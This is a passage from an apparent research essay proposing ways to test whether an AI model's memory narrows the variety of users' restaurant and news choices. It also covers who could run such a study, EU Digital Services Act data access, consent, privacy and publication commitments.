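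A loss of variety is more serious in news than in dinner suggestions. Tan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that stores a record of a user's frustration and then keeps suggesting negative news stories about people from abroad, which could reinforce stereotypes and leave out other important issues.

If memory simply matches people better, those with the broadest tastes should still end up with the broadest choices. Matz and colleagues checked this for their catalogue agents and found that most of the personalized ones gave people with varied tastes selections hardly more varied than anyone else's. The main exception was the agent that knew the person's own picks from the same catalogue, especially when it chose everything at once. Researchers could make the same comparison between starting and final breadth in each group.

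If people whose assistant has memory enjoy their meals more than people whose assistant doesn't, a smaller range of meals may suit them. The comparison has to be between groups because people in the DeepMind trial found the chatbot more useful with each session whether or not it had memory. The main objection is that satisfied people may not know what they missed. Most of the incomplete answers in Cahyono's tests gave no sign that anything was missing. If Ruth is happy with Thai food every week, that may also be because the assistant has changed what she likes.

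To test for informed endorsement, researchers could show Ruth her year of meals, the notes the assistant used, and the restaurants it would have suggested without those notes, then ask whether she wants to continue with memory. She would know the alternatives, but she would still judge them by tastes that memory may have shaped. Researchers could ask the same question of people who have never used an assistant with memory. Memory hasn't shaped their tastes, but they don't know what a year with it is like, so they aren't ideal judges either.

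A change that disappears when Ruth turns memory off seems less worrying than one that lasts, and the washout directly measures whether it disappears. But she can miss a year of good meals even if the narrowing is reversible, and she won't reverse it if she doesn't know it has happened. A lasting change can also be welcome, as when someone discovers a favourite cuisine and keeps eating it.

Researchers could measure willingness to explore by offering everyone a choice between a voucher for a familiar restaurant and a larger one for somewhere new. If people whose assistant had memory require an extra €6 to try the new place and others require €3, memory has made them less willing to explore. But people who know what they like have less reason to explore, so their reluctance could be a sign that the assistant succeeded in helping them find their favourites sooner.

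A variation on the voucher test could help distinguish better matching from lost exploration. Researchers would give a random share of each group a free meal at a randomly chosen, unfamiliar restaurant and ask how it compared with their usual places. If memory had matched people well, those whose assistants had memory should be more disappointed by the new restaurant than those whose assistants did not. If they often preferred the new restaurant, they had probably been missing places they would like more. One meal is a small sample of what a city offers, so the results would be informative only when averaged over many people.

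Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an assistant explores. This would avoid imposing one view of how much variety is good, but users would have no reason to change the setting unless they knew their choices had narrowed.

### Who could run the study

Only the company that runs an assistant can switch memory on and off for thousands of its existing users. It may also have a commercial reason to find out whether memory narrows their choices. Holtz and colleagues cite evidence that Spotify users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If diversity is the cause, a company could lose customers by adding a feature that narrows choices. But a company that found narrowing might prefer not to publish it, so outside researchers should hold a copy of the data and have the right to report the results.

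Academics could run the study without the company's help by paying people to change their memory settings. They could not have the assistant record memories without using them, so they would lose that comparison. Paying 5,310 people for an hour a month over 16 months would cost up to $1.7 million at the $20 an hour that DeepMind paid.

In Europe, researchers may soon be able to request data from OpenAI. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026), ChatGPT now counts as a "very large online search engine" under the EU's law on online platforms, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. These include giving data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights.

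The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalize recommendations, and results of tests of new features. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and explain how they will protect personal data. A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a request.

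These rules govern access to data, so researchers could ask for the results of a memory experiment but would still depend on OpenAI to run one. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) also note that how far the obligations extend beyond ChatGPT's search function to ordinary chats is unsettled. A study of restaurants might not qualify as research on systemic risk, but a study of whether memory narrows the news people see would be more likely to, because the law names media pluralism as a concern.

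### Consent, privacy and publication

People should agree in advance to a year in which the assistant may record information about them without using it. Behnam and Wang cite a study of ChatGPT's memory in which most users found that what it had kept did not match their expectations, so researchers should show everyone typical entries before asking for consent. They can say that the study compares versions of memory but not mention variety, since people who know the hypothesis may start making more varied choices.

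Researchers can give participants the full explanation at the end. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had left early, which version they had used and why. Participants could then have their data permanently deleted, and one person did. In a year-long study, people should also be able to switch memory on or off at any time and still keep sending their card statements.

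Those statements can reveal illness, religion or debt, and chats often contain information about other people. Reducing each record to the share of meals in each category and deleting the rest would be safest, but the researchers might then be unable to correct a mistake in the categories. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original records in a secure system until the analysis is complete and export only the category totals.

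The researchers should commit to publishing the result whatever it is, along with their code, the number of people in each group at every stage, and any departures from the plan. Holtz and colleagues left the number of observations out of their entropy tables because of confidentiality concerns. If a memory study did the same, other researchers would find it harder to judge whether people who like variety had dropped out.
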